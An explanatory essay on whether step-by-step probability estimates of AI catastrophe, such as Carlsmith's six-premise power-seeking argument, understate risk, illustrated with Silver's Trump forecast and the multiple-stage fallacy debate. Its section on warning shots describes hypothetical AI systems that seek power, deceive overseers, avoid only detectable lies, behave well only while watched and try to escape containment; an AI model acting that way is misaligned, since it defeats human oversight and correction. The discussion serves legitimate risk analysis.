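# Do step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe understate the risk when causes interact?

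## What a chain estimate is and why it might be too low

A chain estimate assigns a probability to an outcome when there are no past cases to count. The estimator lists steps that must all happen for the outcome to occur, gives each step a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the outcome is usually an AI catastrophe, meaning an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors permanently without control over their future.

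Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, known as "p(doom)", used to circulate mainly among specialists. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation post brought them to millions of people, who found AI researchers talking of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), collects figures from 0% to almost 100% and points out that no historical precedent exists to calibrate them against. The method used to produce the numbers therefore matters. Some people multiply the probabilities of successive steps, and critics have long suspected that multiplying many steps gives too low an answer, especially when the steps influence one another or when catastrophe could happen in several different ways.

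### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the argument goes back to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for their own ends would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the scenario into six premises. The table lists them in plain words, with his probability for each and the running product.

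| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
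| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and told readers to treat it as tentative. When he used low-end and high-end probabilities for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

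In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen from 5% to above 10%. In late 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. That probability has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises, so it isn't a revision of the earlier estimate. The method is still in use. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from 2026, considers eleven claims, any one of which would be enough to avert doom, and multiplies the chances that each fails.

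### "And", "or" and the product rule

A chain estimate assumes that a disaster requires several conditions at once. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, calls such a model conjunctive. It calls a model disjunctive if any one of several conditions would cause the disaster. A disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and no less probable than the most probable condition in a disjunctive one. Real disasters can mix the two. For example, conditions 1 and 2 together might be enough, or condition 3 alone.

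Growiec and Prettner use a mixed model with two routes to doom. In the first, transformative AI arrives, takes over and is misaligned (its goals conflict with human flourishing). In the second, it arrives, takes over, starts out aligned, and later goes wrong in a way that nobody can correct. If every probability is 50%, the first route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and the second, which has four conditions, has a probability of 6.25%. An AI cannot start out both aligned and misaligned, so the routes exclude each other and their probabilities add up to about 19%. When two events can happen together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the general formula subtracts it once: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

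For "and", everything turns on conditional probability. The probability of B given A, written P(B given A), is the share of A's probability in which B also happens:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, so P(B given A) equals P(B). Two coin tosses are independent, but in most places rain today and rain tomorrow are not.

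Rearranging the definition gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and a third event extends it in the same way:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the product rule. It is exact, and it does not require the events to be independent. To see why, write each conditional probability out as a fraction:

P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]

Written as ratios, the chain is P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)], which simplifies to P(A and B and C) as long as P(A) and P(A and B) are not zero. This holds whether A causes B, B causes A, or the two are unrelated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale disaster by the probability that such a disaster ends in an existential outcome. They write that this step "requires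 no independence assumption" and add that it does not demonstrate causation either.

Out of 1,000 possible futures that match Carlsmith's beliefs, the powerful planning systems become feasible in 650. There are strong incentives to build them in 80% of those 650, or 520. The safe versions are much harder to build in 40% of those 520, or 208. Each percentage applies only to the futures left after the previous step, so if feasibility makes strong incentives more likely, the 80% already includes that effect.

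People go wrong by multiplying the wrong probabilities. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%, but B's probability rises to 80% if A happens. The probability of both is 50% × 80% = 40%. An estimator who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%, because they used the overall probability of B instead of the probability of B given A.

Carlsmith makes every premise after the first conditional on all the earlier ones, so it is unfair to object that the form of his estimate assumes independence. His comments also show him trying to apply those conditions when he assigns probabilities. For the fourth premise, he writes that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once he conditions on strong incentives and on the difficulty of building safe systems.

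An appendix to the report gives a way to check this. In it, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, leaving out the one about incentives. Without that premise, he lowers his probability that safe systems are much harder to build from 40% to 35%, because he thinks unsafe systems would look less attractive to deploy if incentives were weak. If strong incentives have a probability of 80%, and x is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build when incentives are weak, then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x = 35%, so x is 15%. Carlsmith's numbers therefore make this premise more than twice as likely with strong incentives as without them. His numbers are round, so the 15% is only a rough estimate, but he is plainly not treating the premises as independent.

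Summaries of the argument can easily omit the conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises as unconditional claims and says so in a footnote. This is harmless there because Thorstad challenges the reasons for believing the premises and doesn't multiply probabilities. But a reader who estimated the probability of each unconditional claim separately and then multiplied the results would make the mistake that Carlsmith's notation is meant to prevent.

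### The biases Carlsmith lists

A correct formula can still produce a bad estimate, and Carlsmith names three ways his could. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a misleadingly small probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages.

People may update too little on the earlier premises. To estimate the fifth step, they have to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, and then ask what happens next. They may instead imagine something closer to the present. Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If the right conditional probabilities for Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises were 80% and 60% (figures invented for illustration) instead of his 65% and 40%, the total would be about 9.5%, nearly double his estimate.

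He also worries that the answer may depend on the number of premises. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. An estimator who never goes above 90% can give a three-step argument at most 73%, a six-step argument at most 53%, and a twelve-step argument at most 28%, even if all three arguments describe the same future. Splitting one 90% step into two equal halves should give two steps of about 95% each. If the estimator writes 90% for both, the total falls only because the step was split.

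And the conclusion can be true when a premise is false. Carlsmith accepts this one outright. His product is the probability that all six premises hold, whereas the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI is

P(all six premises hold) + P(catastrophe, but at least one premise fails)

and the second term cannot be negative. He therefore calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He guesses that such cases would add a percentage point or two. That allowance covers only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking; AI that empowers the wrong people lies outside his estimate altogether. Sienicki and Sienicki write the corresponding term into their own formula, for existential outcomes that arrive without a prior disaster, and insist that nobody may drop it without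 explicitly assuming that it is zero.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should stop using chains, because compressing an argument into a few premises can hide steps that really are required. For example, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers roughly the same ground as Carlsmith's last five. Anyone who gives it a single probability still has to judge whether the systems would be misaligned, whether people would deploy them anyway and whether anyone could stop them, but readers can't see those judgments. Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do need many things to happen.

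This seems right as far as it goes, though Carlsmith's own test of the worry is weak. The three-premise version in his appendix gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or a little under 5%, which is close to his original estimate. But he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, so the match is not independent support. He also admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone who had never seen the longer list might have reached a different estimate.

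### Two meanings of "understate"

The claim that a chain estimate understates the risk can mean that the total is lower than the estimator's own beliefs imply, or that it is lower than the evidence warrants. Someone who thinks B has an 80% probability given A but writes down 50% makes the first kind of mistake, which can be found without any knowledge of AI. The second kind can occur even when the estimator's numbers are consistent with each other.

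In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares multiplied three of his own probabilities and got 77%, which he said seemed "a bit too low", partly because he had probably not allowed properly for the multiple-stage problem. A chain estimate can also seem too high to the person who made it. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, the eleven steps multiply to 42.2%, which the writer thinks is too high because expert forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%. Giving the forecasters 60% of the weight lowers the estimate to about 17.4% (0.4 × 42.2% + 0.6 × 0.88%).

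People often make the two complaints together. In the public comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where Carlsmith first posted his estimate, one reader found 5% far too low and guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the main methodological reason for the disagreement. It may have been, but if the reader was simply more pessimistic about alignment, they would still have disagreed widely even if Carlsmith had corrected every conditional probability. His move from 5% to above 10% is also ambiguous. He could have raised the estimate because of new evidence about AI or because he discovered that the old numbers had never matched his beliefs, and only the second reason would count against the method.

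The charge of incoherence is much easier to test than the charge that 5% was too low for the evidence of 2021. An estimator can answer the same question in three steps and in twelve, or estimate the chance of survival as well as the chance of doom, and check whether the answers are consistent. The second charge depends on facts about AI, and the lack of precedents that Growiec and Prettner describe makes it hard to settle.

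### Three things called interaction

"The causes interact" is an equally slippery phrase. Suppose a house explodes only if there is both a gas leak and a spark.

Leaks and sparks may be statistically dependent, so that learning of one makes the other more likely. For example, an earthquake could crack pipes and bring down power lines, producing both a leak and a spark even though neither causes the other. Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar example for AI, in which essential institutions that rely on the same models or infrastructure may fail together.

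Or one cause may make the other more likely. For example, a resident who smells gas may light a match to look for the source. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that competitive pressure may similarly weaken safeguards, and that dependence on AI may leave people fewer ways to intervene. One event can also lower the probability of another. Carlsmith expects that serious failures by AI systems could lead to product recalls, new laws or even global bans, each of which would make the next step towards catastrophe less likely.

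Whether the earthquake or the match is responsible for the spark doesn't affect the multiplication, because P(spark given leak) includes both. It does matter a good deal for prevention, since fixing the leak stops the resident from striking a match but does nothing about the power lines.

Finally, the leak and the spark interact in the sense that neither can cause an explosion without the other. Epidemiologists use this sense when they call a complete set of conditions that produces a disease a sufficient cause. Conditions can interact in this way without tending to occur together. If a leak and a spark each have a probability of 10% and are independent, the chance of an explosion is 1%. The chain already includes this kind of interaction because it requires every step to happen, so the interaction is no reason to raise the estimate.

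## When the steps of a chain depend on one another

Statistical dependence, by contrast, changes the probabilities that belong in the chain. The best-known example is a forecast from August 2015, when Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame in which party leaders might try to stop him. He gave Trump no better than a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

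Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't refute the forecast, since 2% events sometimes happen, but in a May 2016 review quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver judged that his early forecasts had been overconfident and that the lack of a statistical model may have been most of the problem. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, says Silver had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because there were too few past nominations to build a model on. Silver later thought he should have started at 10–12%. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecast based only on polls, pointed out in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) that the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment but low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost.

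The explanation that matters most for chain estimates comes from Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016). In *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, they argue that Silver treated the stages like six tosses of a coin, although whatever helps a candidate win one stage tends to help with the others, and winning brings momentum. They also test his estimate for consistency. Seventeen candidates originally ran, and all of them faced roughly similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, the chances would add up to only 34%, but somebody had to win. This test shows that Silver was inconsistent only if he would have given every candidate the same 50% at every stage. He could reply that Trump was unusually weak, and Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam concede that some of the stages seem to apply only to Trump, but their point about dependence doesn't rely on the test.

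### Yudkowsky's diagnosis and Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky described the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016, using Silver's forecast as his main example. He listed three faults: poor conditioning on the earlier stages, neglect of alternative routes to the outcome, and a preference for middling numbers. Carlsmith later saw the same three faults as dangers for his own estimate. Poor conditioning, which Yudkowsky puts first, comes in two versions.

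In the simpler version, the estimator multiplies the wrong probabilities. Yudkowsky guesses that when Silver thought about the delegate stage, he pictured Trump as he already saw him, a weak candidate struggling to collect delegates. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had just survived four stages that were supposed to eliminate him, and asked what he would then believe about Trump and Republican voters.

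People can make the other version of the mistake even if they know the rule. Imagining that Trump has won four stages "for some reason" changes people's beliefs less than watching him win them. Yudkowsky suggests that people don't realise how much they would have to revise their picture of the world after being surprised that badly.

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky reads the market figure as something like a 90% chance of getting enough delegates and an 80% chance of winning the convention after that.

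The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. By March, traders in the markets knew how Trump had survived, including his margins and which rivals had dropped out, whereas in August Silver could condition only on Trump having survived. Poor conditioning in the last two stages also can't explain the whole error. Four stages at 50%, followed by the markets' 74% for the last two together, give 4.6%, well below the 10–12% that Silver later preferred. If that later figure is right, his estimates for the first four stages were also too low. Silver may have made the same mistake there, since a candidate who keeps his lead under heavy scrutiny is more likely to win the first votes.

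Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. Kaufman had listed the many things that could go wrong and found success unlikely, which Yudkowsky called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he gave a low probability to simulating his brain being too expensive, because a civilisation able to scan it would very probably have cheap and powerful computers.

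Kaufman had not made the simple version of the mistake, but he conceded the other. He wrote that it is really hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has seen A, B and C happen and has fully absorbed the surprise, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described how later estimates should change if the earlier steps unexpectedly went well. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that everything would go well until he was safely frozen and stored. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That industry would also put money into revival, which would reduce nearly all the later risks. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to look for explanations like this behind some thirty events and adjust each probability to fit.

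Kaufman still defends the method, and his main evidence is the conversion funnel. A company that wants to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers estimates the share who pass each step and multiplies the shares. According to Kaufman, this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The funnel does show that multiplying stages can work. But a company can count how many people reach the payment page and how many of them pay, so its figures are already conditional. Someone forecasting a unique event has no such counts and has to imagine the conditions instead. Another reader, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, offered more relevant evidence, recalling that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is one person's recollection, but those forecasters were predicting real events and had good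 records.

Some readers took the term "multiple-stage fallacy" to mean that nobody should multiply the probabilities of stages at all. Others called this misreading the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the product rule is false. In their view, a chain can go wrong only if someone uses the wrong numbers or treats an optional step as required.

### Two possible worlds

A small example shows how large an error the wrong numbers can cause. Suppose a catastrophe needs five steps, and the world is either dangerous, with a probability of 0.9 for each step, or safer, with a probability of 0.3 for each. The estimator has no idea which world this is and gives each world a probability of 50%.

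Taken alone, every step has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. An estimator who multiplies these gets 0.6 to the fifth power, which is 7.8%. The right way is to work out the answer in each world and then average:

P(all five steps) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 29.6%

The true probability is nearly four times as high as the estimate, although 0.6 is exactly right for every step taken by itself.

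The product rule gives the same 29.6% if the estimator uses conditional probabilities. The first step is three times as likely in the dangerous world, so if it happens, the probability of the dangerous world rises from 50% to 75%. The probability of the second step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75, and if that step happens too, the dangerous world becomes even more probable.

| Step | Probability of the dangerous world before the step | Probability of the step, given the earlier ones | Running product | Running product using 0.6 each time |
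|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 | 29.6% | 7.8% |

In this example, the five steps are independent within each world, like tosses of a loaded coin, and no step causes any other. They depend on one another only because the estimator doesn't know which coin is in use, and each toss provides a little evidence about that.

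The size of the error depends on how much the possible worlds differ. If the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.55 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, each step alone would still have a probability of 0.6, but the true joint probability would be 8.3%, only slightly more than 7.8%. At the other extreme, suppose there is a 60% chance that every step is certain and a 40% chance that every step is impossible. Each step alone again has a probability of 0.6, but once the first has happened the rest must follow, so the joint probability is 60%.

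The example also shows roughly how much updating too little lowers the estimate. Suppose the estimator conditions on the earlier steps, but moves each probability only half as far from 0.6 as they should. The five probabilities are then about 0.60, 0.68, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75, and their product is 16%, little more than half of what it should be. None of these probabilities seems carelessly chosen, and the estimator could truthfully say that each was conditional on the earlier steps. In all these cases, the multiplication is correct and the error comes from the inputs.

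### Why people may update too little

AronT, a pseudonymous writer on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people nearly always make this mistake when they estimate the risk from AI. In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), AronT claims that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers, mainly because people condition poorly rather than because they neglect alternative routes. AronT is about 75% confident that these claims are largely correct.

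AronT argues that people estimate the probability of each step in an AI scenario using general beliefs about how the world works, and that the same belief often affects several steps. AronT gives two examples from Carlsmith's premises. Someone who thinks change tends to come in sudden jumps will be more inclined to believe both that alignment is hard and that AI systems could take over. Someone who thinks societies cope badly with strong incentives will be more inclined to believe both that companies will want to build powerful planning systems and that they will deploy them unsafely. AronT also cites as evidence correlations among the answers that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to different premises.

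Someone might doubt that alignment is hard because they expect change to be gradual. At the takeover step, they have to suppose that alignment turned out to be hard after all. They can easily state that supposition, but they find it difficult to give up some of their belief in gradual change, which also makes takeover look unlikely to them. In the two-worlds example, this person agrees to imagine that the first three steps have happened but keeps thinking mostly about the safer world.

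AronT adds that people often estimate these probabilities because somebody else disagrees with them. If the early steps happen against the estimator's expectations, the estimator has reason to give more weight to the views of whoever did expect them, even without following that person's reasoning. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without having learned anything about how to value Boeing, because the losses suggest that market prices reflect information the trader lacks.

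The first part of this argument is persuasive, but how much it matters depends on who is making the estimate. Learning that an early step is true should raise someone's probabilities for the later steps only to the extent that it is news to them. Carlsmith gave 80% to strong incentives, so learning that the incentives were strong would not have surprised him much. A sceptic who gave that step 10% would have to revise far more. Poor conditioning should therefore most distort the estimates of people who find the whole scenario improbable.

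The trading analogy is weaker, because several different views may have predicted the early steps. Suppose one person expects companies to build and deploy misaligned AI systems, which then take over. Another also expects companies to build and deploy such systems, but thinks that people would bring them back under control. If companies do deploy misaligned systems, both people have earned some trust. The estimator should raise the probability of takeover only to the extent that the views that predicted the early steps also predict takeover.

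A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether somebody has conditioned enough. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He broke the argument into five stages, in each of which something might save humanity. He estimated the chances of humanity not being saved at each stage as 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that he had explicitly conditioned each estimate on the failure of the earlier stages. He also thought Silver's case was different, because Trump seemed very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, whereas misaligned AI systems could exist without being anywhere near certain to kill everyone.

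Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that believing your estimates are conditional doesn't make them so. He objected in particular to Bentham's Bulldog taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by how uncertain such claims usually are. Harms imagines someone who estimates, year by year, humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI for the next century. When they reach 2093, they have no particular ideas about that year, so they write down 99%, which sounds reasonable. Doing the same for all hundred years gives a 63% chance of extinction. The estimator never thought about what the world would be like if humanity had already survived until 2093, so the 99% isn't actually conditional on that survival.

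This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the 2.6% is too low. To show that, Harms would need to identify a stage whose estimate doesn't reflect the outcomes of earlier stages. One candidate is the second of the two stages about alignment. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that ordinary training produces aligned systems and, if it fails, a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods succeed. If ordinary training failed because alignment is very hard, the more sophisticated methods would be less likely to succeed too. On the other hand, researchers who had watched one method fail would know much more about the problem. Only Bentham's Bulldog could say whether the two numbers are equal because these considerations balance or because 70% felt about right both times.

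### A theorem about ideal reasoners

AronT also offers a supporting mathematical result, based on *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes an idealised reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The paper treats these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 90% means a price of 90 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader running a reasonably fast program can exploit the prices by making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

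AronT combines two of the paper's theorems. One concerns a fast program that prints an endless list of provable statements, whose proofs may be extremely long. A logical inductor eventually learns to give each new statement a probability close to 1 as it appears, long before anyone could work through the proof. If it kept pricing the statements too low, a trader could repeatedly buy the underpriced shares and profit without limit. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could not immediately check the claims that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced by intuition, but came to trust new ones after verifying enough of the old.

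According to the other theorem, a logical inductor that takes some statements as given is still a logical inductor, now for the theory with those statements added. This remains true if it takes one more statement from the list as given each day. Together, the theorems imply that for any fast program whose statements are all consistent with each other and with the starting theory,

P(statement n + 1, given statements 1 to n) → 1 as n grows

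where the probability is the one the reasoner holds on day n. The statements need not be provable from the starting theory, and the reasoner may have given each of them a low probability at first. AronT concludes that an ideal reasoner, once it supposes that a simple process has been right many times, learns to trust the process without understanding it, and that people should do the same.

The mathematics is sound, but it has almost no bearing on a chain of five or six steps, because it describes what happens as the list grows without end. *Logical Induction* also proves that any finite stretch of the reasoner's beliefs can be wrong. The reasoner would still be a logical inductor if someone replaced all its probabilities on the 23rd day, or on the first six days, with nonsense. The theorem is therefore compatible with any conditional probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises.

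It can also be unclear which process to trust. Suppose two programs print the same five steps towards catastrophe, and then one prints a sixth step while the other prints its negation. If both lists are consistent, the theorem applies to both programs. After five correct statements their records are identical, but the reasoner can't give a probability close to 1 to both the sixth step and its negation. The theorem guarantees trust in the long run in whichever list the reasoner takes as given, but it gives no reason at step six to prefer one list to the other. People who accept the first four premises about AI and disagree about the fifth are in much the same position.

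Finally, the theorem is about ideal reasoners, while AronT's main claim is that actual people update too little. That psychological claim needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers could ask forecasters in advance for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a candidate wins the nomination if he wins the first two contests, and compare these with the same forecasters' estimates once he has won both. They would have to allow for everything else the forecasters had learned in the meantime. AronT reports often seeing the claim that multiplying stages gives low answers in practice, but no good evidence for it.

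### When an early failure is a warning

So far each step has made the next more likely, but the opposite can also happen. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce, a statistics teacher, notes that success at one stage of a campaign can reduce the odds at the next. A candidate who surges ahead, for instance, may give rivals a reason to unite. When one event makes another less likely, the two are negatively dependent, and multiplying their unconditional probabilities overstates the chance that both happen.

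An early AI failure could make later ones less likely by frightening people into acting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems cause a serious but limited disaster, and a 50% chance overall that society's defences later fail against more capable systems. If the disaster leads people to strengthen those defences, the chance that they fail might be 30% after a disaster and 70% without one. Multiplying the two overall figures gives a 25% chance of a disaster followed by failed defences, but the true probability is 50% × 30% = 15%.

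Carlsmith discusses this possibility under the name "warning shots" and gives reasons to expect them. Weaker AI systems are easier to correct. They are also more likely to misbehave in situations where they will get caught, because they are worse at foreseeing it. So if AI power-seeking is a problem, people will plausibly see it first in systems they can still control. Researchers may even try to provoke such behaviour in contained environments. Carlsmith would prefer the warnings to come early, when systems are easier to control and there is more time to learn from them. If capabilities advance very quickly, there may be little time between the first clear warning and systems too powerful to correct.

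Some people go further and think that warnings will be enough as long as progress is gradual. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that people should notice a real problem well before it became catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't continue with systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways.

Carlsmith finds this too optimistic, because people can recognise a problem without solving it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings may become rarer even if the systems are no safer, and people may conclude that they have fixed the problem. He adds in a footnote that the period of visible misbehaviour could be very short, because an AI system that understands why power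 would be useful may soon understand why it shouldn't get caught seeking it.

His remaining reason is that some companies or governments may deploy the available systems even if everyone knows they are dangerous, because they think the risk is smaller than others do or are willing to take it for profit or advantage. That puts pressure on their more cautious competitors to follow. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

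Carlsmith writes that warning shots, such as AI systems trying to deceive people or escape from contained environments, are also important evidence that the techniques used to train these systems don't work well. An early failure can therefore raise the probability of later steps, because it suggests that training is unreliable, but it can also lower that probability by making people act.

To see how these effects combine in the two worlds, suppose an early failure has a 90% chance in the dangerous world and a 30% chance in the safer one. If nobody reacts, the later defences have an 80% chance of failing in the dangerous world and a 20% chance in the safer one. Suppose also that people do react to an early failure, and that their reaction halves both of these later risks. After an early failure there is a 75% chance that this is the dangerous world, so the defences fail with a probability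 of 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 32.5%. Their overall probability of failing, which includes the cases with no early failure, is 30.5%. The two effects almost cancel out, and multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 18.3%, close to the true 19.5%. The dependence turns negative only if the reaction is stronger than this. If the reaction cut the later risks by three quarters, the unconditional method would give about 12%, compared with a true figure of about 10%.

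The fourth premise in Carlsmith's chain includes a trillion dollars of damage, which would itself be a warning. His 40% for the fifth premise is therefore an estimate for a world that already has strong reason to react. Someone who assumed that people would be no more concerned than they are today could easily estimate too high a probability.

Bentham's Bulldog treats the reaction as a separate stage. He gives a 60% chance that, if AI systems are misaligned, people will catch them attempting something terrible and shut them down. Harms restates this, with Bentham's Bulldog's agreement, as a worldwide ban that slows development until somebody solves alignment. Without that stage, the 2.6% estimate would be about 6.5%. The 60% applies only to worlds where both ordinary training and more sophisticated methods have failed to produce aligned systems. It has to cover obvious failures, which people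 would be more likely to notice and respond to by stopping, as well as cases where the methods taught the systems to behave well only while someone was watching. In those cases, there might be nothing to notice until it was too late to stop the systems.

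## How people choose numbers for the steps

Someone can properly imagine a world where the earlier steps have happened and still choose a bad number for the next one because they prefer middling numbers. This preference is one of the faults Yudkowsky described.

### How small errors compound

Suppose every step in a chain has a conditional probability of 95%, but the estimator dislikes sounding certain and writes 85%. Each number is then 0.85/0.95, or about 89%, of its correct value, so after n steps the estimate is (0.85/0.95)ⁿ times the correct probability.

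| Number of steps | Product at 95% each | Product at 85% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% |
| 3 | 86% | 61% |
| 6 | 74% | 38% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% |

Few readers would quarrel with 85% for any single step, yet the ten-step estimate is only a third of what it should be.

The same habit can also make an estimate too high. If a step really has a 2% chance and a cautious estimator writes 10%, the product is five times too high, whatever the other steps are. A chain with five steps at 95% and one at 2% has a probability of 1.5%. An estimator who writes 85% for the likely steps and 10% for the unlikely one gets 4.4%, nearly three times too high. The error on the unlikely step outweighs the errors on the five likely ones because caution can change a small probability by a much larger factor. Writing 50% instead of 95% roughly halves the product, but writing 50% instead of 2% multiplies it by 25.

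Nobody has to be timid to make this mistake, since random error has the same effect. Suppose someone judges a probability P by calling to mind cases where the step happens and cases where it doesn't, and mistakes one kind for the other in a share d of them. On average their estimate will be

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d

If d is 10%, a true probability of 95% becomes an estimate of 86%, 2% becomes about 12%, and 50% doesn't change. Shifting estimates towards 50% therefore makes the overall probability too low when every step is likely, but can make it too high when one step is very unlikely.

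### Whether people avoid extreme numbers

The evidence that people avoid extremes is mixed, even within the work of the same psychologists. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated annual US deaths from each of 41 causes. They generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Their estimates were 183 deaths from botulism, which killed about two people a year, and under 24,000 from heart disease, which killed about 738,000.

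But when people said how sure they were of an answer, they gave extreme odds far too readily. Participants judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, but should have been right 99% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were right 90% of the time. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and how to avoid overconfidence, but was still right only 83% of the time when giving odds of 50 to 1 or more.

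If people estimating the steps of a chain behave like this, the product of their estimates may well be too high. Six steps at 98% each multiply to 89%, but if each step happens only 83% of the time, the right answer is 33%. Overconfidence that a step will fail makes the product too low. These experiments can't show whether Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives is too low or too high, but they make it hard to assume that people's estimates are always too close to 50%.

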